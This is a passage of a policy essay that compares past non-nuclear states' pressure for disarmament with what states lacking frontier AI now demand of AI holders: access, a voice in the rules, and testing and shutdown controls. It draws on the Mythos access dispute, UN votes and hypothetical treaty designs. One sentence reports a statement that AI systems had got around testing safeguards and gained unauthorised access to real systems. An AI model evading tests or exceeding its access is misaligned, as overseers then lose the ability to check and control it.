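Egeland names Austria, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland among the states admitted to the Conference on Disarmament in the 1990s. All five signed the humanitarian statement of 2012. Full membership had not satisfied them, perhaps because the conference had negotiated no treaty since it finished work on the test ban in 1996. Giving a state a seat without real influence may well give it a new grievance as well as a platform.

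These roles sometimes softened what a person said while in the chair, but there is no clear case of one making a country stop pressing for disarmament. Sweden gave up much of its pressure, but it did so for military protection.

### When standing became pressure

Giovannini (2024), in *Leading by Norms*, calls the non-nuclear states' record of success mixed and worth studying for the conditions behind it. The cases suggest six, with very uneven support:

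1. The nuclear powers needed the state's vote or consent by a fixed date, and feared what would happen without it. The evidence for this is the firmest, since it held in 1968, 1995 and 2000. The fear matters as much as the date. In 2026 the five also needed consensus, but another failed conference apparently did not worry them enough.
2. The state could carry out its threat without harming itself. Support for this is fairly good. Blocking a document in 2000 was a believable threat, while letting the NPT lapse in 1995 was not. Brazil shows that it is not enough, because its refusal of stricter inspections cost it little and won no disarmament.
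3. The state did not depend on a nuclear-armed ally for its defence, or hope to. Sweden and Slovenia support this strongly. It explains which states kept pressing better than it explains which of them succeeded.
4. The state worked with countries from several blocs that agreed on a single text. This was true in 2000 and 2017, but four of the same countries helped to lead both campaigns, so they hardly count as two separate tests.
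5. Milder methods had already failed. Egel and Ward (2022), in *Hierarchy, revisionism, and subordinate actors*, argue that weak states are likely to attack the ideas behind a hierarchy when other attempts at reform have been frustrated and they have the social and political resources to do it. This fits the ban campaign but not the quiet years after 2001, and it predicts bolder tactics, not concessions.
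6. The state had itself given up a weapon. The evidence for this is weak. It helped South Africa to get a hearing in 1995 and probably the presidency of the ban treaty's Review Conference in 2026, but Ireland and Mexico pressed just as hard without it.

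## What states without frontier AI have demanded so far

By December 2026, no state had renounced frontier AI. The non-nuclear states could argue that they had promised to forgo nuclear weapons and that the nuclear powers owed them disarmament in return, but states without frontier AI have made no such promise. They lack it because they cannot afford to build it, or because a company or government elsewhere decides whether they may use it, and many of their demands are for more of it.

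States without frontier AI are making demands more often. At the General Assembly's opening week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Broadly, these states want access to AI and the means to build it, a voice in the rules, and limits on the AI holders, meaning the states and companies that can build frontier AI or decide who may use it.

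### Who has frontier AI, and what keeps others out

A handful of companies in the United States and China control frontier AI, along with the two governments that can give those companies orders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American developers. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada build less capable general models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI lay with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

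Most countries cannot afford to build a frontier model, even if no one tries to stop them. Building one takes huge numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, and engineers whom the big companies already employ.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports to most other countries, including several NATO members. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before the caps took effect.

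A company can also decide who gets to use its model. Most customers use frontier models over the internet, so the developer can cut them off at any time. Open-weight models, many of them from Chinese companies, are an important exception because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. A country without its own frontier model is therefore only partly excluded from AI, since it can still use a fairly good model.

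### The case of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, could hack so well that it threatened computer security worldwide. The company gave a preview version to selected organisations, mostly American companies, so that they could repair their software first, and did not put the model on sale. By June about 200 organisations, including the US government, had the preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

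Anthropic had good reason to be cautious, since a model that finds thousands of software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. But governments outside its programme, Project Glasswing, had to protect their banks and power stations without knowing what the model had found.

Britain got the most access of any foreign government. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the preview, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had already acted on the results. The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic but could not test the model. According to Gizmodo, the Dutch agency said the flaws' impact was hard to verify without technical details.

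The European Commission complained more openly. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it had tried for weeks without success to get access, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 more organisations, and that Anthropic reportedly told the Commission to ask Washington for permission. This account is second-hand, but what Washington did in June makes it easier to believe.

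The Commission's best help came from OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own new model in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Glasswing. Public complaints, competition from OpenAI or Anthropic's own plans could each explain the change.

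On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order covering Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The order cited national security and required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. ENISA then learned that it would not get Mythos after all, while two American firms, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview. The Next Web notes that the order did not seem to specify which existing users could keep access, so Anthropic was apparently deciding case by case.

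The US government first let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Its order to a single company had shut every foreign user out of two commercial products for nearly three weeks.

Even Britain cannot count on testing models before their release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI for testing, although similar American bodies had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This had not happened before with an Anthropic model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so this may have been a single decision rather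 than a policy. But Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner quoted in the article, said that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models.

The European complaints were mostly about being left out. The Commission wanted to use Mythos, whereas the New Agenda Coalition, which included Ireland, wanted the nuclear powers to get rid of their weapons, not share them.

### Access and capacity

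Developing countries make a broader version of the same demand. They want computing power, trained people and the ability to check whether a model is safe for them to use.

They made this case at a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing through shared regional pools of chips. The summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged the same groups to invest more in AI in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Guterres has also proposed a global fund for this purpose.

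Testing matters because models can be less safe in languages their developers neglected. A UN scientific panel on AI made this point about languages from Africa to the Caribbean in a brief published the day before the summit. A country where people speak one of these languages can't rely on safety tests that an American company ran in English.

States with frontier AI find access the easiest demand to support, at least in general terms. The United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution in 2024 that promised to help developing countries with AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the American text and more than 140 the Chinese one, but neither text bound its sponsor to supply anything. Companies also support wider access because it brings them customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster in the Global South,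 though his support may not extend to models that can break into banks.

The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, treats the gap in technology as part of a much older grievance. In its *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), adopted on 25 September, its foreign ministers say that "inequitable structures and outcomes" persist in the world's trading, financial, monetary and technological systems, a complaint they trace back to the group's founding in 1964. Its members include Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, which all belong to the New Agenda Coalition. But the group issues its declarations jointly with China, so one of the two main AI holders is joining in the complaint, which has no close parallel in the nuclear campaigns.

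### A voice in the rules

Mottley said in Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to share their views on "the rules that affect them". The General Assembly gives each of them a vote, and it has passed non-binding resolutions on AI since 2023.

| Date | Subject | Who led | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | Austria | 152 to 4, 11 abstentions | For |
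| March 2024 | Safe AI for development | United States | Adopted without a vote | Sponsor |
| July 2024 | Building AI capacity | China | Adopted without a vote | Joined consensus |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Austria | 166 to 3, 15 abstentions | For |
| August 2025 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Costa Rica and Spain | Adopted without a vote | Did not force a vote |
| November 2025 (First Committee) | Autonomous weapons | Austria | 156 to 5, 8 abstentions | Against |
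| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | Guterres, who proposed the list | 117 to 2, 2 abstentions | Against |

The August 2025 resolution created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write reports meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It is not allowed to deal with military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to all governments, with no power to make rules. States without frontier AI can therefore take part in the discussions, but they gained no control over any model.

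Even so, the United States came to oppose the panel. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted no. America's European and Asian allies voted yes, as did Russia and China. The American position had hardened after Donald Trump returned to office, and the panel's very limited powers are unlikely to explain the change.

The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He was presumably not counting the Assembly's debates of the previous two years, which all of them could have joined. His figure still suggests how few governments had been present when the holders and their allies discussed AI among themselves.

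### Limits on the AI holders

The oldest demand for limits concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Austria's 2023 resolution cited an "urgent need" to address them and asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views. The next resolution set up consultations in New York. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after three years of votes with large majorities, Guterres was still asking governments to start negotiating a treaty. Such a treaty would limit how armies use AI but would not restrict which models companies build.

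On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The initial signatories included leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They asked companies to accept pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crossed a capability threshold.

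The statement says that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It does not say whose AI systems these were or name any country or company that should change its behaviour. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by the next day.

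Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France got several AI companies to sign a declaration of their own, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It covers much of the same ground as the September statement, in more careful language:

| Subject | September statement | Paris Call, 9 November |
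|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation | Companies support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Who checks | Possibly a new international institution | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Commitment to share information, and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
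| Shutting models down | Not mentioned | Companies will have mechanisms to shut down models within their control |
| Company signatories | None | Nine, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |

Different governments drafted the two texts, so the second is not a version of the first that the companies watered down. But its qualifications, such as "where appropriate", resemble those in the thirteen steps. The Paris Call goes further on a few points. It requires the mechanisms for shutting models down, and its governments promise protected channels for employees who report dangers. It sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacked teeth.

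The Dutch government's version lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Early reports put the number at six. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, so the list had evidently grown. The United States did not sign at the launch, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. China, Google and Meta also stayed out.

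In a video message to Bridgetown, Macron argued that accepting the Paris principles should be a condition for access to markets. The Paris Call contains no such condition.

At the end of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted it to cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. The deadline makes this more specific than Article VI of the NPT, but no government has agreed to it. UN News, which allAfrica republished, quotes Guterres as asking only that members "begin discussions". His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to act.

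Mottley's demands were much more concrete. In an interview at the summit, she agreed that an AI company should compensate Barbados if its agent broke into a local bank, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to block the company's models during an emergency. She added that the switch "has to be a condition of the sale". This is a customer's demand, and Barbados could in principle put it into law without asking Washington or Beijing, though it is a very small customer.

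### Hosts, chairs and panel seats

Mottley is also the best example so far of someone using an honorific role to criticise the AI holders. Barbados co-hosted a UN summit, which gave her a large audience but no control over the technology. She said there that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power. The role did not silence her, but the UN probably chose Barbados partly because she was already known for this kind of criticism, especially of how rich countries lend to poor ones.

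Spain and Costa Rica led the talks that created the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, and Estonia and El Salvador chaired the Dialogue's preparations. Spain and Estonia later signed the September statement, but Costa Rica and El Salvador did not sign at the launch. Two signatories out of four is little evidence of a link between these roles and signing, particularly as several other EU members signed without having had such a role.

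Individuals have also used their positions to press for action. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, wrote in *Fortune* that the risks were "at our front door" and that a roadmap for dealing with them already existed (Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). The panel also mildly criticised the AI companies in its brief on languages. Finlay runs a non-profit organisation and the panel's members speak for themselves, so neither represents a government.

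Britain has been more cautious. It signed the Paris Call but not the September statement, which came out three weeks after Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testers. That same week its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Britain has reason not to pick sides, both because it wants to mediate and because it hopes to test the next model before its release.

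### The old disarmament states

Only two of the New Agenda Coalition's eight founders, Ireland and South Africa, signed the September statement at its launch. None of the eight appears on the Dutch government's list of Paris signatories. Sweden did not sign in September, although Norway, Finland, Denmark and Iceland did. It had held an election eight days earlier, which may explain its absence.

The states that later led the humanitarian and ban-treaty campaigns against nuclear weapons have been more prominent than the states that gave them up. Norway launched the September statement with Finland, Austria wrote the resolutions on autonomous weapons, and Costa Rica helped create the UN's AI panel. South Africa and Kazakhstan, which both gave up nuclear weapons, signed the September statement, but it does not mention nuclear weapons.

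## Would states excluded from frontier AI turn on the AI holders?

For excluded states to press the AI holders as the New Agenda Coalition pressed the nuclear powers, seven things would have to be true:

1. An agreement names who may build frontier AI.
2. Those holders make a promise that others can quote against them.
3. The excluded states give something up in return.
4. They hold offices that give them a platform.
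5. They can vote somewhere the holders have no veto.
6. They can bear the cost of annoying the holders.
7. They want limits on the holders more than they want access for themselves.

A treaty could name the states that hold frontier AI, commit them to a promise, require a sacrifice from the excluded states, and provide offices and votes. It is much more doubtful that excluded states could risk dissenting, or that they mainly want limits on frontier AI.

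### How well the NPT fits

No treaty like the NPT exists for AI, so most of the evidence comes from proposals. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers disagree about how well the comparison holds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and its inspectors as among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. Sceptics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, that private companies build it, that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

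Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the fit is poor, because we can learn from it that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the NPT, but it doesn't support copying the treaty for AI.

In one study in the review, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the NPT with the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the United States and China have reached that point with AI.

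### Who would be allowed to build it

An AI agreement could avoid the NPT's division of states into two classes by applying the same ban to all its members. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all members, including the United States and China, from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some of the leading models of mid-2025 needed.

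But the draft treats countries equally only on training. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Any country that wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week. A university in Cape Town could therefore need American and Chinese permission for a fairly modest project. Companies would also keep the more powerful models they had already trained.

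Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement would work without the two leading countries and that a small council can react faster. Both points are reasonable, but other countries might still resent it.

Other proposals exclude countries in different ways. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the most advanced chips to countries that do not join. A country could end its exclusion by joining, so its resentment would depend on the terms of joining. The "NPT+" that Hatz describes, which would allow a limited spread of advanced AI and share its benefits, is closer to the nuclear model. Whether a treaty writes the inequality into law matters, because non-nuclear states have usually criticised the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises more than they have criticised India, Pakistan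 or Israel.

### The promise and the sacrifice

In the Paris Call of November 2026, the signatories loosely promise wide access to AI by affirming a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). A country that lost access to a model could cite this wording in protest, but the government that cut it off could defend the decision by pointing to the words "safe, secure". In any case, neither the United States nor China signed at the launch.

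A treaty would probably contain a firmer promise. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the nuclear powers offered two things in the NPT, disarmament and a share of peaceful nuclear technology. Proposals for AI treaties tend to borrow the offer of technology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, reports that sharing AI resources could attract states behind the frontier. Those states could hold the AI holders to that promise, but they would then be pressing for more AI.

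A limit on training would in one way be a better promise than Article VI, because it would set a precise threshold of 10²⁴ operations. But the excluded states might have no evidence if a holder exceeded it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China. It may share details with other members if its director thinks this could reduce the risk of human extinction.

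States excluded from frontier AI have sacrificed less than states that renounced nuclear weapons. A country that could never afford a frontier model gives up very little by promising not to build one. The best counterargument is that Ireland had no nuclear industry to give up either, yet it pressed the nuclear powers to disarm as hard as South Africa, which had dismantled six bombs. Ireland had made a binding promise in exchange for one from the nuclear powers, and that was enough reason to press them.

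Some excluded countries also have a real option to build frontier AI, which they could give up. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's introduction to an interview with him. If those countries agreed not to build them, they would lose a possible industry as well as a possible weapon, which is more than Ireland gave up. But the larger loss makes them less likely to agree, and Leicht wants them to build.

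### Offices and votes

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals backed by about $10 million, suggests that middle powers could test models independently and serve as neutral parties in verifying an agreement. Both roles would give a country expertise and an audience. But a tester needs the AI holders' cooperation and a verifier has to look impartial, so either might be slow to criticise them. A damaging report would carry more weight, though, if it came from a government that had stayed out of the argument.

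The draft treaty shows how holders could control an honorary role. Its Executive Council could invite countries to discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote. Because the Council would choose whom to invite, a country that criticised Washington or Beijing too loudly might not be asked back. The Council could also dismiss the head of the technical body. A chair elected by all the members for a fixed term would be much more independent.

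A state that wants to mediate has its own reasons for restraint. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on AI guardrails, but needs the United States and China on board. The Netherlands and South Korea have led summits on military AI. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, presents these summits as a pragmatic alternative to treaty talks, based on voluntary coordination.

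Excluded states have enough votes to pass resolutions in the UN General Assembly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites UN figures showing that 118 of the 193 member states had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and that only seven had taken part in all of them. Those 118 alone could form a simple majority. The Assembly has already taken up sensitive issues, adopting its first resolution on AI and nuclear risk in 2025.

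But these votes do not bind anyone, and an AI treaty might give excluded states less say than the NPT does. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, all members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments. The Executive Council could ignore the recommendations and adopt its own amendments without a vote of the other members.

The excluded states' stronger source of leverage is that the AI holders may need them to follow the rules too. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review essay, describes this as perhaps the best argument for involving more countries, since a developer could move to wherever the rules do not apply. A small country that refused to join could therefore matter more than its share of the vote suggests, if it had enough electricity and chips to host a developer.

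### Companies are holders too

Excluded states can use AI companies' need for customers as leverage, which Ireland and Mexico could not do with nuclear arsenals. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place with no frontier developer that can still influence how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate, whether through its market, its regional influence or its regulations. A country with a large market can demand test results as a condition of sale without needing any votes at the UN.

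But a company can offer only what its own government allows. Anthropic shut off its newest models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure it complied with the American order of June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A country that had negotiated guaranteed access would probably have lost it too.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless argues that private bodies are the best long-term route to international cooperation, because they work across borders more easily than governments do. This may be true of testing standards, but private bodies would not have helped in June, when the obstacle was a government.

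### The cost of dissent

Countries that use American models are in some ways like umbrella states. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* warns that middle powers are bringing foreign models into their armed forces, often without adequate protection against the supplier withdrawing them. Sweden's experience with the ban treaty suggests that such countries will avoid offending the United States.

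The June order was a small test of whether excluded states would turn on the AI holders. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would give institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). The US government then cut them all off. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called for more control over a technology they now considered critical infrastructure. Yet many of them did not mention the United States directly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. They mostly talked about their own supply of AI, even though they had an obvious grievance against the United States.

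The best reply is that states are less tied to an AI supplier than to a nuclear ally. Any country can download a Chinese open-weight model, while Sweden had no comparably easy way to get a nuclear deterrent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers to keep enough AI capacity of their own to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Some middle powers also supply products that the AI holders need. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use.

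How far this helps depends on what Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. A large gap gives an excluded country a serious grievance, but the country can risk a quarrel with an AI holder only when the gap is small. Only countries that control a vital part of the supply chain avoid this problem, and the Carnegie researchers advise them to use that control to secure continued access.

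### Limits or access

The clearest evidence that excluded states want limits is the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI. Within four days, 26 countries supported it, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language report. But the leaders who signed the call also ask that oversight be strengthened "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" (President of the Republic of Finland). Most of the original signatories lead fairly rich countries, which can already buy good models and have more to lose from dangerous ones.

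Poorer countries have put access to AI first. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends that governments build research capacity and policy expertise. When India hosted the international AI summit, it stressed sharing AI's benefits among nations.

Most researchers who advise middle powers agree that access to frontier AI is important, but they agree on little else. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries should compete to adapt frontier AI for use in their governments and economies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country develop and use the technology in its own interests. Leicht's joint project would go furthest by turning some excluded countries into holders. Astralis is an exception because it wants middle powers to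 gain leverage and then use it to make AI safer.

A government may want both to use frontier AI and to guard against its dangers. Outside testing serves both aims. They conflict when a treaty limits training, because a country that supports the limit delays the better model it was hoping to buy. Non-nuclear states could demand disarmament and still keep their reactors, because reactors don't depend on bombs. With AI, the same model may be used to help doctors and to break into banks.

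Scher and colleagues propose a limit that would leave existing models in use and allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These terms would make the limit easier for excluded states to support, though many would still wonder what they were missing.

### A hypothetical agreement in two versions

There is fairly little research on how an AI agreement should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the exit rules of arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT and the ban treaty, and finds that none sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a five-year AI agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

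In this hypothetical case, the United States and China conclude an agreement with 148 other states in 2028. The two governments license six companies to train frontier models up to a fixed limit. The other members promise to train nothing near that size and to let inspectors into their data centres. In return, the two governments promise that outsiders will test every new model before release, that no member will lose access without 90 days' notice, and that members will get a shared pool of computing power. A small state without frontier AI chairs the review conference.

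The permanent version of the agreement has no end date, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The renewable version ends after five years unless at least 76 of the 150 members vote to continue it, and it turns the three promises into benchmarks with target dates. The majority vote differs from Finke's proposal, but it gives the excluded states the voting power that non-nuclear states had in 1995. In the third year, two of the companies release models without outside tests.

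| | Permanent | Renewable every five years |
|---|---|---|
| What the untested models amount to | A broken promise | A missed benchmark before a vote |
| Review conference | Holders can block criticism | Members' findings feed into the vote |
| What the holders need | Continued inspections | Continued inspections and 76 votes |
| Main threat | Refusing cooperation, or leaving | Voting no, or staying away |
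| Likely concession | A new statement of intent | Late tests, more computing power, individual favours |

Under the permanent version, the chair puts the untested models on the agenda, and the holders weaken the text until it mentions only "challenges". The excluded states win a large vote in the General Assembly. A few with big markets ban the two models until someone tests them, which probably worries the companies more than the vote. Others could refuse inspections, but that would break their own promise and alarm their neighbours. Leaving the agreement would be even worse if it copies the draft treaty, because a departing country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

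Under the renewable version, the holders start counting votes in the fourth year. They arrange the missing tests, since this takes little effort and removes their opponents' best argument. They also make private offers to wavering governments, such as early access to the next model. The opponents need 75 members to vote no or stay away, and each of those members has a reason to let the others take the risk. The United States built its majority for permanent extension in 1995 partly by lobbying governments one at a time. The agreement probably continues, but the excluded states at least get their tests.

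Excluded states should win more concessions from the AI holders under an agreement with a renewal date than under a permanent one, but mainly ones the holders can deliver quickly. A lower limit on training would be much harder to get.

The excluded states' threat also depends on who would suffer if the agreement ended. In 1995 the nuclear powers badly wanted the treaty to survive, but an AI holder might be glad to see an AI agreement end. If the agreement limits its companies, a government that wants them to develop AI faster could welcome a failed vote and blame the excluded states for it. This risk is greater in Finke's version, because the agreement could end if the members failed to agree on conditions.

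It would help to change the default so that, if the holders missed their benchmarks, the limits on them stayed in force while the other members' promises lapsed. Only the holders would then be worse off for missing a benchmark. They would resist signing such a clause, and it would be dangerous if any of the released members could build superintelligence.

### Would the pressure strengthen the agreement or break it?

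Some pressure from excluded states would probably strengthen an AI agreement. Finke assumes that nobody could physically stop a great power from breaking one, so its main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. Excluded states could increase the damage to a violator's reputation by publicising violations and buying from someone else. Finke notes that reputation matters most if countries with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain. The AI holders would have less reason to care about other countries' opinions if they came to need very little from them.

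A renewal date is also risky because companies that expected the agreement to end could spend its last years preparing to expand. Like excluded states, they could lobby governments over the renewal. Finke therefore gives a fixed time limit a low score for showing whether AI has become safe, although it scores well on simplicity and precedent.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the treaties in Finke's survey, shows the risk from excluded states that are nearly strong enough to compete. It allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. Japan resented this and gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Japan could leave because it had the means to build the ships. If a country like Barbados left an AI agreement in protest, very little would change, but a group of rich democracies with $500 billion to spend could destroy the agreement by leaving.

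More countries may be able to do so over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² within five years, which is below the reporting threshold in their draft. They would therefore ban much AI research as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that restrictions probably cannot last, because better algorithms are likely to let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

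This gives excluded states growing leverage, whereas the non-nuclear states lost theirs after 1995. But using it would be dangerous, because the draft treaty would allow members to sabotage or bomb the computing facilities of a country that tried to build superintelligence, even one that had left the agreement. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, worries about a middle power that loses jobs to AI and gets few of its benefits, and cites Weimar Germany as an example of what national humiliation can lead to. The comparison is rather dramatic, but a government in that position would have less to lose by leaving the agreement. The AI holders would have a practical reason to keep their promises about access, because the countries most able to break the agreement could also build a frontier model without the holders' help.
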